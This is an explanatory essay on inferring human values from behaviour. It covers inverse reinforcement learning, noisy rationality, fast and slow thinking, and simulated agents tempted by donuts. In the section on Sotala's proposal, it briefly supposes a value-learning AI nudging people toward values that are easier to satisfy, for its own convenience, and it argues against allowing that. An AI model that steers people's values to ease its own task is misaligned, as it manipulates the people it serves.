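# Inferring human values with models of fast and slow thinking

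## Choices, preferences and two kinds of thinking

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people value from evidence, instead of writing the values down for it. Most of the evidence is behaviour, such as what people buy, click on, drive past or rate highly, and behaviour can mislead. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. A host who judges by the empty bowl will refill it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill. The eating looks much the same in all of these cases, so an observer who wants to know what the guest values also needs an account of how the guest's wishes lead to actions, including mistaken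 ones.

One family of proposals models the guest as two systems. System 1, which is fast and automatic, produces the impulse to reach for the next chip, while System 2, which is slow and deliberate, produces the judgment that it would be better to stop. The observer infers the guest's values from System 2. The idea draws on economics, psychology and machine learning, which use different names for many of the same concepts.

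### Working backwards from behaviour

Economists call the host's inference revealed preference, the assumption that a person's choices show what they prefer. The assumption has served economics well, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of theorems that support it. They show that any ordering of outcomes that satisfies certain consistency axioms can be represented on a numerical scale, so an analyst can use a record of a person's choices to measure how much they like each option. Designers of recommender systems often make the same assumption when they treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one the user finds most rewarding.

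In machine learning the numerical scale is a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the agent. A policy is a complete description of what the agent does in every situation. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. For example, a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss learns a winning policy by trial and error. Nobody knows how to write down the reward function for most of what people do, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards and infers the reward function from an agent's behaviour. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, estimated how travellers trade off factors such as traffic,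 distance, hills and scenery. Routes recommended using these estimates were 16 to 24% better on the developers' overall measure of quality.

Copying the drivers would be simpler than inferring a reward function, but a system that copies them repeats their wrong turns and has little guidance on roads they never took. A reward function can apply to new roads, and a system that has one may do better than the people it learned from.

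To infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, an observer has to know how the reward function produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process, including its errors, the planner. In their notation, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Even perfect observation yields only π, which different pairs of p and R can produce. The guest at the party might love chips and have a sound planner, or might want to stop eating them and have a planner that fails within reach of a bowl. Both pairs give the same policy. Every attempt to infer rewards from behaviour alone therefore makes some assumption about the planner, whether stated or not.

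### Noisy rationality

The commonest assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in physics. People usually pick better options and err at random, less often when the error is costly. If V(a) is the value of option a, and σ is a noise parameter greater than zero, then the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = exp(V(a)/σ) ÷ [the sum of exp(V(b)/σ) over all the options b]

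Take a person for whom salad is worth 3 and chips are worth 2, with σ = 1. The probability of salad is e³/(e³ + e²), about 0.73, so this person picks the worse option roughly one time in four. Raise the value of salad to 5 and the mistake becomes rarer, about one time in twenty. Noise matters as well. With the original values, halving σ lifts the choice of salad to 88%, while a very large σ turns the choice into a coin toss. (Many papers write the formula with a "rationality parameter" β that multiplies the value. It is the inverse of σ, and a high β means little noise.)

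Inverting the formula gives the gap in value as σ times the logarithm of the odds. An observer who sees salad chosen 73 times in 100, and assumes σ is 1, infers a gap of about 1. The observer cannot infer the values themselves, because values of 103 and 102 would produce the same choices as 3 and 2. Even with endless repetitions of this one choice, the observer could not distinguish a gap of 1 when σ is 1 from a gap of 2 when σ is 2. These are small examples of the problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of the data can single out one answer.

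Economists derive the formula by assuming a person who makes no mistakes. The person always takes the best option, but passing influences that the analyst cannot observe change which option is best from one moment to the next. AI researchers more often read the same formula as describing someone who errs. Rawat and Rust show that the mathematics of the two traditions yields identical choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from choice frequencies whether a surprising choice was a mistake or reflected a passing preference.

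For many purposes this does no harm. Random errors make the preferred option look less strongly preferred than it is, but over enough choices the person still picks it most often. Errors that repeat in the same direction can make the wrong option look preferred. Suppose the person above still values salad at 3 and chips at 2, but eats the chips nine times out of ten when the bowl is within reach. With σ = 1, the formula now implies that the person values chips 2.2 more than salad. Watching a thousand more evenings would only make the observer more certain of this. Changing σ does not help either. For any σ, the formula implies that a person picks the better of two options more than half the time, so the observer will still conclude that the person prefers whichever option they pick more often.

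In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. They also work through an example in which someone eats twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A model that allows only for random error infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their own model, which also allows for giving in to temptation when passing the shop, gives a probability of only 0.59 that the person prefers the café. The probability is higher if one assumes from the start that heavy noise is unlikely. Three meals are very little evidence, but the two models favor opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about how the person plans.

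Noisy rationality remains the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed noise parameter treats bias as uniform noise. They illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model fitted to such answers would learn to score the wrong answer above the right one.

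Inferring preferences with a model of human choice that is wrong goes by the name of misspecification.

### Bounded rationality and dynamic inconsistency

Systematic errors have several sources, and they call for different planners.

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by time, memory, information or computing power. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people under such limits satisfice, meaning they settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. Someone who signs up for the third insurance plan on a list of forty may have stable preferences. The choice reflects both those preferences and the tedium of reading plans, so an observer who ignores the tedium will overestimate how much the person values the third plan.

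Dynamic inconsistency is choosing one thing for later and reversing the choice when the time comes. Evans and colleagues give the usual example with money. Suppose a person divides the value of any sum by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both sums are thirty days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day arrives, the person takes the $100. Someone who discounted the future by a constant percentage per day would never reverse in this way, because thirty extra days would shrink both values in the same proportion.

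People sometimes anticipate the reversal. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the example of people who pay a personal trainer to get them out of bed at six. A rational agent could simply get up and would not need the trainer. These commitments are valuable evidence for an observer because they show a person acting against a choice they will later want to make. However, they do not establish which of the two choices to honour. If a person is a succession of selves, one for each day, the observer has to decide which self's preferences to favour, and Peysakhovich counts this as a reason to prefer a model with two lasting systems inside one person.

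### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists call such models dual-process theories. These theories have no agreed terminology, and *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* (Türkoğlu and Demir, 2026) lists sixteen contrasts that different authors have drawn between the two kinds of processing. In their common core, System 1 is fast, automatic and largely independent of working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about. System 2 is slow, effortful and limited by that store. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented many of the errors that complicate value learning, attributed quick intuitive judgments to System 1 and the monitoring and correction of those judgments to System 2. On that account, the Linda answer comes from System 1, and System 2 does not correct it. Researchers still dispute whether the listed features occur together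 as two coherent systems.

There are two main accounts of how the systems interact. In the default-interventionist account, System 1 continually produces responses, and System 2 intervenes only when needed, to check a response and perhaps override it. In the parallel-competitive account, both systems run at once and compete for control of behaviour. In hybrid accounts, conflict between intuitions triggers System 2.

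The difference matters to anyone inferring values from choices. If System 2 works by intervening, an action it left alone is ambiguous, since System 2 may have evaluated and accepted it or never evaluated it at all. If the two systems compete, every action is either a blend of both or a win for one, and the observer needs to know how the competition is decided. A simple race is an unlikely rule, because the faster system would nearly always win. Diederich (2023), in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, argues that most dual-process models are verbal descriptions that make no testable predictions, and that researchers tend to assign a choice to one system or the other after the fact. For instance, a choice may be quick because it was easy, not because it was intuitive.

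The models built for value learning are at least explicit. In Peysakhovich's version, System 1 suggests an action and System 2 can depart from it by incurring a cognitive control cost, which grows with how much System 1 would lose by the change. This cost is high when a donut is on the table, but lower when the choice concerns tomorrow's snack, because System 1 has less at stake today. The same person therefore eats a donut now and commits to kale for tomorrow. This reproduces dynamic inconsistency without assuming a new self for each day. Peysakhovich notes that words like "suggest" are shorthand and don't mean that two little people are fighting inside the head.

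### Habits and plans

Researchers who study learning draw a related distinction between model-free and model-based learning. Model-free learning stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that followed it in the past. Looking up a stored value is quick and takes little effort, but the values go out of date when the world changes. Model-based learning builds a model of what leads to what and uses it to plan, which takes more effort but adapts to changes at once. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, describe how researchers have mapped model-free learning onto the fast system and model-based learning onto the slow one.

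*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes the classic demonstration, in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever, and afterwards returned the lever. Rats with moderate training didn't press it, but rats with extensive training kept pressing for food they now had reason to avoid. An observer who applied revealed preference to the second group would conclude that they liked the food.

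The usual test in people is the two-step task. The player first chooses between A and B, each of which leads to one of two second stages. A leads to the first of these stages 70% of the time, and B leads to the other 70% of the time. The player then picks between options whose probabilities of paying off change slowly. Suppose a player chooses A, ends up in the stage that B usually leads to, and wins money. Habit favours choosing A again, because A came before a reward. Someone who plans ahead switches to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the stage that paid. People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns.

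This split fits the chips and the donut fairly well. Peysakhovich suggests that after a few donuts, a model-free System 1 will have learned that donuts are delicious, but the harm to a diet comes too late for it to register. That would explain why the two systems pursue different rewards. But habits and plans match automatic and controlled thinking only loosely. The evidence for habits and plans comes largely from tasks like the one above, while the evidence for automatic and controlled thinking comes from others. Researchers also disagree about what a habit is. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares the stored-value account with a rival one.

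Habits are not simply errors, either, because they save effort and, in a stable world, tend towards actions that work well. Human observers seem to underestimate their influence. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a commuter who took the same route home either twice or eight times, then opened a shortcut on the map and asked what the commuter would do. In the two groups, 94% and 86% predicted the shortcut. Yet in an earlier study of virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times then missed half of the shortcuts available to them. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people treat behaviour as planned as naturally as the designers of IRL do.

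### Two questions

The two systems may be hard to recover from data, because an observer sees only one stream of behaviour. Dividing it between a System 1 and a System 2, each with its own reward function, means estimating more unknowns than ordinary IRL does from the same choices. Other evidence might help, such as how long a choice took, what the person committed to beforehand, or what they say about it a week later.

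Even if a model correctly divides a person's choices between the two systems, we still need to know whether either system holds the person's values. Researchers who build these models mostly settle this by assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of System 2, the long-run self, as the actual ones. Peysakhovich can say unambiguously whether an intervention leaves a person better off, provided that System 2's utility is the person's true utility. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as a person's error or true preference, which behaviour alone cannot supply. The assumption is easy to accept for the guest with the chips, but harder for a guest who has deliberated carefully, relying on a foolish diet book, and refuses harmless food all evening.

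## The case from cognitive science for modelling how people decide

Several proposals for value learning are based on findings from psychology and neuroscience about how people decide, and include no algorithm or experiment of their own. They differ on where in a person an AI system should look for values.

### Prediction and inversion

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest argument. Predicting what someone will do requires only records of behaviour, but inferring the mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's opinion, also requires a theory of how that state produces behaviour. The paper calls this kind of inference an inversion problem.

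Their analogy is sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long a pulse of sound takes to come back. To turn that time into a distance, the commander needs the speed of sound in water, which varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. If an echo takes two seconds, the object is 1,500 metres away if sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, but 1,450 metres away if it travels at 1,450. A thousand more echoes would fix the return time very precisely but leave the speed just as uncertain. People who collect clicks and purchases often think they can interpret that data directly, without anything like the physics needed to interpret sonar.

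To show what goes wrong, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. It reliably replaces the milk. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. When these run out, the pantry orders large bags, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, yet the owner would be about as happy without it. This happens even though the example assumes a manufacturer who only wants customers to enjoy the pantry in the long run. Buying small bags was an act of restraint, like hiring a personal trainer, and some of the best evidence of what the owner wanted. Once the pantry does the shopping, the owner no longer gets to make that choice. The pantry is fictional, but Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an audit of Facebook that found a similar gap between what users click on and what they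 say they want.

Automated X-ray reading is a more practical case. Developers seldom know what was wrong with each patient, so they train their systems on radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They may also feel that a positive result is "due" after a run of negatives. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no automated system that accounts for radiologists' fatigue, and developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been at work.

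This example makes it easy to see why more data would not help. Developers test such a system by comparing its output on new X-rays with what radiologists said about them. A system that has learned the radiologists' habitual mistakes will score higher on this test than one that avoids them, and extra data will help it learn the mistakes more thoroughly. (Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general theorem about the limits of inference from behaviour.)

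A hospital can sometimes check a radiologist's diagnosis against what happens to the patient, and engineers can check a sonar reading against a known distance, but there is no such check for a preference inferred from the Doritos in the pantry. In a footnote, Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose "more deliberately and consciously", and mention System 2 as one name for the part of a person that would do so. They concede that nobody can ever hope to measure true preferences, or perhaps even say what that would mean. The sonar analogy shows that the observer needs a theory, but it makes the problem look more tractable than it is, because an observer of preferences has no independent way to calibrate that theory.

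Their suggestions for getting closer run into the same difficulty. One is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Suppose a tempting kind of post attracts 60% of a user's clicks but only 40% of the user's comments, which take more thought. Comments are still partly impulsive, so an analyst who wants to know what the user would choose after full deliberation has to extend the trend beyond the data. The answer might be 20% if the trend continues in a straight line, or 35% if it flattens out. Choosing between these estimates requires a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour. Psychologists' theories mostly predict the direction of an effect but not its size, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that formal methods for combining such theories with machine learning do not yet exist.

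### A hidden utility function

If the observer needs a theory of the mind, neuroscience is an obvious place to look. Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, drew on a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, according to which at least three brain systems compute values that feed into a final choice. Two are the model-based planner and the model-free store of habits. The third is the Pavlovian system, an inborn tendency to approach good things and withdraw from bad ones. This tendency can be very inflexible. In one experiment, food moved away whenever an animal approached it and came closer whenever the animal retreated, yet the animals could not help approaching.

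Conflict among the three systems might explain why people's choices violate the consistency axioms that revealed preference relies on. Muehlhauser suggested that only the planner may have something close to a coherent utility function, a single numerical scale for outcomes, and that it stays hidden because the other two systems also influence what people do. On reflection, Muehlhauser might accept an extrapolation of the planner's preferences as "my values" and reject the other two as "dumb systems" that evolved because they took few resources to run. This would make it easier to pursue coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if its moral development went further.

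In his short post, Muehlhauser cautioned that scientists did not know how the three systems combine or whether the planner has a coherent utility function. Yudkowsky distrusted such a convenient answer. He expected someone to discard two of the systems and then announce, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

A reader of the post asked where the planner gets its goals. This seems to me the hardest question for the proposal.

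A planner works out which actions lead to which outcomes, but something has to rank those outcomes first. If the ranking comes from inborn reactions to food, pain and company, a planner without those reactions has nothing to plan for. Dayan allows for this in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, where he imagines all three systems sharing one utility function but still choosing differently because habits go out of date and reflexes misfire. In that case, the planner's choices would be the best evidence of a person's values, even though those values would belong to the whole person and not just the planner.

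The science behind the proposal has also become less settled. Muehlhauser called the three-system account part of the leading theory of choice, but *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) had already reported evidence that complicates it. The researchers scanned people's brains during a task that separates habits from plans. They expected a signal in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, to track habit alone, but it reflected both habit and planning, in the same proportions as people's choices did.

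Later work questioned the evidence for habits in the two-step task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* found that participants had misunderstood the task, and that all evidence of model-free learning disappeared when the instructions were rewritten as a story with causes and effects. Its simulations showed that someone who plans with a mistaken picture of the task can appear to act partly from planning and partly from habit. An observer who attributes a choice to habit will discount it as evidence of what the person wants. But if the choice came from a plan based on a false belief, the observer should keep the goal inferred from it and correct the belief.

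Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets in which 594 people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of several pictures. A standard model-free learner becomes less likely to repeat a response that has turned out wrong. People avoided past mistakes when they had few pictures to learn, but largely stopped doing so when they had six. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthens whatever response a person makes, right or wrong. In simulations, the slow process performed at chance by itself, but alongside working memory it came to favour good options because working memory had caused them to be chosen more often. If human habits work like this, they reflect earlier choices and contain no values of their own. Collins does not rule out a larger role for model-free learning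 in other tasks.

Some researchers doubt that choosing requires computing values. Hayden and Niv point out that anyone can immediately tell whether a car is better than an orange without putting a value on the orange. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) fitted flexible models to a large dataset of human learning and concluded that people draw on much richer memories than a running estimate of reward. People may still have a planner, but an observer who wants to subtract the other systems' influence from behaviour needs to know what those systems contribute, and researchers still disagree about that.

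### Values as feelings attached to concepts

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites the same chapter by Dayan but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about where values are located. The paper begins by criticising the concept of preferences. In economics, a preference is in effect a rule that maps the state of a person and the world to a choice, regardless of the process in between. Sotala describes a test in which children point at one of two trays, knowing that they will receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with five treats and get the one with two. An observer who judged only by their choices would have to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

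Preferences also leave out experience. Wanting something and liking it depend on different brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. And a list of past preferences gives little guidance when the world changes. American law once held that landowners owned the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Only someone who knew why people cared about owning land could have seen that flights overhead would do the owners little harm.

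Sotala's alternative uses the distinction between reward and value from reinforcement learning. Reward is what an agent receives at a given moment, while the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from then on. A chess position two moves from checkmate has a high value even though it has brought no reward yet. Sotala proposes that people form concepts that group situations with similar prospects of reward, and that the brain records the value of each concept, at least partly, as a good or bad feeling. On this account, human values are the concepts that people have come to care about for their own sake in this way. The feelings spread much as values do in a learning algorithm. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start by refusing trips to the zoo and end up dreading any occasion when a friend might suggest one.

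A value learner built on this idea would find out what a person finds rewarding, map the person's feelings about different concepts, and use the map to predict reactions to new situations. Where feelings conflict, it would imitate how people reason back and forth until one side feels right. Sotala accepts that the outcome may depend on the order in which someone considers dilemmas, so a person may have no single set of final values to discover. The AI might then nudge the person towards whichever set is easiest to satisfy, provided that the person would approve of this under their current values. There is good reason not to leave that decision to the system, since nudging would make its own task easier.

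If Sotala is right, Yudkowsky's joke was accurate, and love and friendship lie in the quick feelings that Muehlhauser was inclined to discard. Neuroscience can show where valuations arise but not which should count, so it cannot settle this disagreement. Sotala prioritizes liking over wanting based on an intuition, and calls this a preliminary conjecture.

Sotala also acknowledges that the proposal is too unspecific to make new predictions. It leaves out dual-process models of moral judgment, which had correctly predicted that less emotional people would make more utilitarian judgments. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. This last gap is awkward because Sotala's first objection to preferences was that they cannot represent a drug addict who wishes not to want the drug. Sotala suggests filling the gap with separate modules for short-term and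 long-term reward, which would bring the proposal closer to a two-system model.

### Brain, body and surroundings

De Oliveira and Corrêa (2020), in *Dynamic Cognition Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that representations inside the head can capture values at all. By "dynamic" they mean that brain, body and environment form one coupled system, in which each part continuously changes the others. The idea draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued, following Martin Heidegger, that nobody can separate a person from the situation in which they act, and on Timothy van Gelder, who proposed that natural cognitive systems are dynamical systems, the kind that physicists describe with differential equations. De Oliveira and Corrêa adopt Randall Beer's version, situated embodied dynamics, which gives the body's structure and the layout of the surroundings as much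 weight as brain activity.

Applied to the party guest, this approach would track how the distance from hand to bowl, the guest's hunger and the pace of the conversation change together. Unlike a theory of fast and slow thinking, it would not attribute the guest's desire for chips to a System 1.

De Oliveira and Corrêa complain that IRL can learn people's errors and biases as if they were valid solutions, because people do not have consistent utility functions. This is a fair criticism of IRL that assumes people behave optimally, but Evans and colleagues had already built a form of IRL without that assumption. De Oliveira and Corrêa offer no learning procedure or test of their own. They describe the dynamic view as a framework that nobody can prove or refute, and they do not explain how an observer with all the right equations would infer a person's values from them. Their emphasis on surroundings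 is still useful to anyone collecting data, since a record of what someone ate means little unless it also includes what was within reach.

### How many systems a model needs

These authors all hold that behaviour is hard to interpret without a model of what produces it, and the radiologist example alone is enough to show this. They disagree about what the model should contain. Muehlhauser counts three systems, Sotala's definition has one map of feelings, and de Oliveira and Corrêa do not divide the mind into systems of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues use the label System 2, but the method they sketch requires only that some behaviours be more automatic than others.

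*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (Sotala, 2019) later argued against a clean division between the two systems. It uses the example of multiplying 17 by 24, a standard case of slow thinking. Someone might begin with 10 times 24, which comes to mind almost automatically, hold the 240 in working memory, and go on to the next step. On this account, slow thinking is largely a series of fast steps. If so, an observer could not infer a person's values by removing System 1 and reading what remained. Slow thinking can also be biased. It corrects an error only when the person has learned a rule for correcting it, and people can learn bad rules, as the guest with the foolish diet book did.

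The most successful inversion that Kleinberg and colleagues describe needs only a model of attention, not a model of two systems. People click more on search results near the top of the page, partly because they stop reading before reaching the rest. Researchers measured this with eye-tracking, and search engines improved once their designers allowed for it. Suppose 90% of users look at the top result and 27% of all users click on it, while 20% look at the fifth result and 10% click on it. Among those who looked, 30% chose the top result and 50% chose the fifth, so the fifth is probably the better answer.

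One set of tastes and one fraction can also explain the pantry example, without two systems. Kleinberg and colleagues point to a formula from behavioural economics in which a person multiplies the value of everything in the future by a fraction, β. Suppose that a large bag of Doritos brings 5 units of pleasure when eaten and 10 units of harm later, that a small bag brings 3 and 2, and that β is 0.4. When a large bag is open on the table, eating it is worth 5 − 0.4 × 10 = 1, so the person eats it. In the shop, both the pleasure and the harm are still to come, so the large bag is worth 0.4 × (5 − 10) = −2 and the small one 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 0.4, and the person buys the small bag. Peysakhovich's model, with its two systems and its cost of control, can produce the same purchases. To choose between the models, an observer would need to see the person in a situation where the two models predict different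 behaviour.

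## Simulations: recovering the goals of agents that err in known ways

A programmer chooses an artificial agent's goals, so we can check whether a program has inferred them correctly. We can't do this with a person, such as the owner of a smart pantry. In these simulations, the programmer gives an agent a reward function and a planner with a known flaw, lets it act, and passes a record of its actions to a second program that tries to recover the reward function. This tests whether an inference method works when its assumptions hold and how far it goes wrong when they don't, but not whether people plan like the agents.

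### A price for self-control

Peysakhovich's method is the first worked-out one for agents with two systems, and its model of the mind comes from economics. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a planner, who cares about the long run, and a doer, whom the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) calls myopic. In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled temptation as reducing a person's utility, by an amount that grows with what the person forgoes by resisting. In 2006 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine modelled impulse control as a game between a patient self and a series of short-lived ones. The impulsive side in such models usually cares only about the present moment, but Peysakhovich's System 1 looks ahead, though it discounts the future steeply. His model also covers long sequences of decisions.

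For a single decision, the person picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ × [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of System 1 and System 2, and a* is the action with the highest r₁. The bracket is the System 1 reward lost by not taking a*, and ψ is the penalty for control per unit lost. System 2 always determines the action if ψ is zero, and System 1 does if ψ is very large.

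Suppose a person on a diet can have a donut or a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while System 2 values them at −1 and 1. If ψ is 3, the donut is worth −1, because choosing it requires no control, and the smoothie is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the person eats the donut.

When the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, each system multiplies tomorrow's rewards by its own discount rate, 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2. The donut is then worth −0.99 and the kale is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81, so the person commits to kale.

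This reversal occurs only for some values of ψ. A person picks kale for today if 1 − ψ is at least −1, so ψ must be at most 2. They pick kale for tomorrow if 0.99 − 0.6ψ is at least −0.99, so ψ must be at most 3.3. Someone with a ψ below 2 picks kale for both days, someone above 3.3 picks the donut for both, and someone in between plans to eat kale tomorrow but eats the donut when the day comes. If both systems discounted at the same rate, the two limits would be equal. Each further day of delay multiplies the upper limit by 0.99/0.6, or 1.65, so a person with a ψ of 5 still picks the donut for tomorrow but picks kale for the day after.

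The model also distinguishes a commitment from an option. Suppose there will be a donut at lunch tomorrow, and the person can pay today to have kale there as well. With a ψ of 3, the money would be wasted, because the person would take the donut anyway. Paying a little to have the donut removed would make more sense. With a ψ below 2, the extra kale might be worth buying, but for less than its full benefit, because System 2 has to allow for the cost of control at lunch.

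### Walking past the donut

Peysakhovich extended the rule to an agent that walks around a grid, one square at a time, until it reaches either a donut or a kale smoothie. The control cost of a step now depends on what System 1 expects to happen afterwards. System 1 can be naive and expect the agent to do what System 1 wants from the next step on, or sophisticated and correctly predict what the agent will do.

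Two decisions are enough to show the difference between a sophisticated and a naive System 1. At each decision the agent can stop or go on, and it gets a donut if it goes on twice. If the agent is certain to stop at the second decision, a sophisticated System 1 predicts this and expects no loss from stopping at the first. A naive System 1 still expects the donut, so it treats stopping at the first decision as a loss.

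On the grid, an agent with a naive System 1 therefore incurs a penalty for every step that does not lead to the donut, and the penalty is larger when the donut is near. With a ψ of 5, the penalty for a step directly away from a donut that is one time step away is 5 × (0.6 − 0.6³) = 1.92. If the donut is five time steps away, the penalty is only 0.25. This agent therefore stays far from the donut on its way to the kale. An agent with a sophisticated System 1 makes a much smaller detour and passes one step from the donut. Its System 1 already expects not to get the donut, so the agent only needs to stay far enough away not to give in.

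Neither path is the shortest route to the kale, which System 2 would take if control carried no penalty. An observer who saw only the detour might conclude that the agent enjoys walking. Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the choice between versions to experiments.

### From the path back to the goals

To infer the rewards, a program starts with a guess at what the donut and the kale are worth to each system. It works out how an agent with those rewards would plan, then uses the noisy-rationality formula to calculate the probability of every step in the record. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record under that guess. The program then changes the guess and repeats the calculation to find the rewards that make the record most likely.

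The planning step depends on whether System 1 is naive or sophisticated. With a naive System 1, the program can subtract the control cost from System 2's reward at every step and treat the result as the reward of an ordinary agent. With a sophisticated System 1, the program can't use a single reward because the two systems discount at different rates. It has to keep a separate running value for each system, and the agent takes the action that maximizes System 2's value plus ψ times System 1's.

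The snack example shows how one stream of behaviour can reveal two sets of rewards. Let x be how much more System 2 values kale than the donut, and let y be ψ times how much more System 1 values the donut than kale. An observer who knows the noise level can infer the net advantage of kale from how often the person chooses it. That advantage is x − y = −1 for today's snack and 0.99x − 0.6y = 0.18 for tomorrow's. Solving the two equations gives the true values, x = 2 and y = 3.

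The choices about today would not have been enough on their own, and the observer also had to know the discount rates. Someone who wrongly believed that System 1 discounts at 0.9 would get x = 12 and y = 13 from the same behaviour. Because y is a product, the observer also cannot tell from the data whether ψ is 3, or ψ is 1.5 and the person's System 1 likes donuts twice as much. The equations recover a patient component and an impatient one, and it is the observer who decides to call the patient one System 2.

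Peysakhovich tested the method with a ψ of 5 and the same rewards and discount rates as above. Simulated agents of both kinds produced 50 trajectories from every possible starting square. Their choices had very little noise (a noise parameter of 0.01), and the inference programs received the true discount rates. Peysakhovich averaged the results over 16 replicates.

Ordinary IRL estimated a positive reward for donuts. An agent that started next to the donut ate it, and a model with a single reward function can explain this only if donuts have a positive reward. A designer who relied on this estimate would choose to give the agent a donut rather than nothing, even though System 2 values the donut at −1. Two-system IRL with the right version of System 1 assigned a positive reward for donuts only to System 1.

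The program that assumed a sophisticated System 1 still recovered the correct order of preferences when the agent's System 1 was naive. But the program that assumed a naive System 1 made the same errors as ordinary IRL when the agent's System 1 was sophisticated. This seems to me the most worrying result in the paper, because both programs had the right number of systems and the right discount rates, and were wrong only about what System 1 expects to happen next.

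The method was also slow, because the program had to solve the planning problem again for every new guess. Searches that improved a guess in small steps got stuck on poor answers. Even for a grid with two items, Peysakhovich needed differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and recombines them. The agents were simple too, with fixed rewards and two systems that both planned by calculation and learned nothing.

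Finally, ordinary IRL was wrong about the donut only because Peysakhovich counts System 2's reward as the true one. System 1 does like donuts.

### Hyperbolic discounting with a single system

A single system that discounts hyperbolically, as in the earlier example of $100 now or $110 a day later, can behave in much the same way. Evans and colleagues built their inference method on agents of this kind, which walk through a neighbourhood looking for somewhere to eat. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a restaurant can be tempting but still a bad choice.

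If a donut brings a reward of 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, and a meal at the vegetarian café brings 3 at each of those times, the café has the higher total reward, 6 to 2. The agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until that reward arrives. At the start, ten steps from the donut shop and thirteen from the café, it values the donut at 10/11 − 8/12 = 0.24 and the café at 3/14 + 3/15 = 0.41, so it sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, though, it values the donut at 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, still three steps away, at only 1.35.

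Alice, one of Evans and colleagues' agents, takes the shortest path to the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. She is Naive, meaning that she expects her future self to weigh things as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she foresees what would happen at the shop and takes a longer route to avoid it. In Peysakhovich's model, the labels go with almost the opposite behaviour, and the agent with the naive System 1 keeps furthest from the donut. The labels in that model describe what one system expects of the other, rather than what a person expects of a later self.

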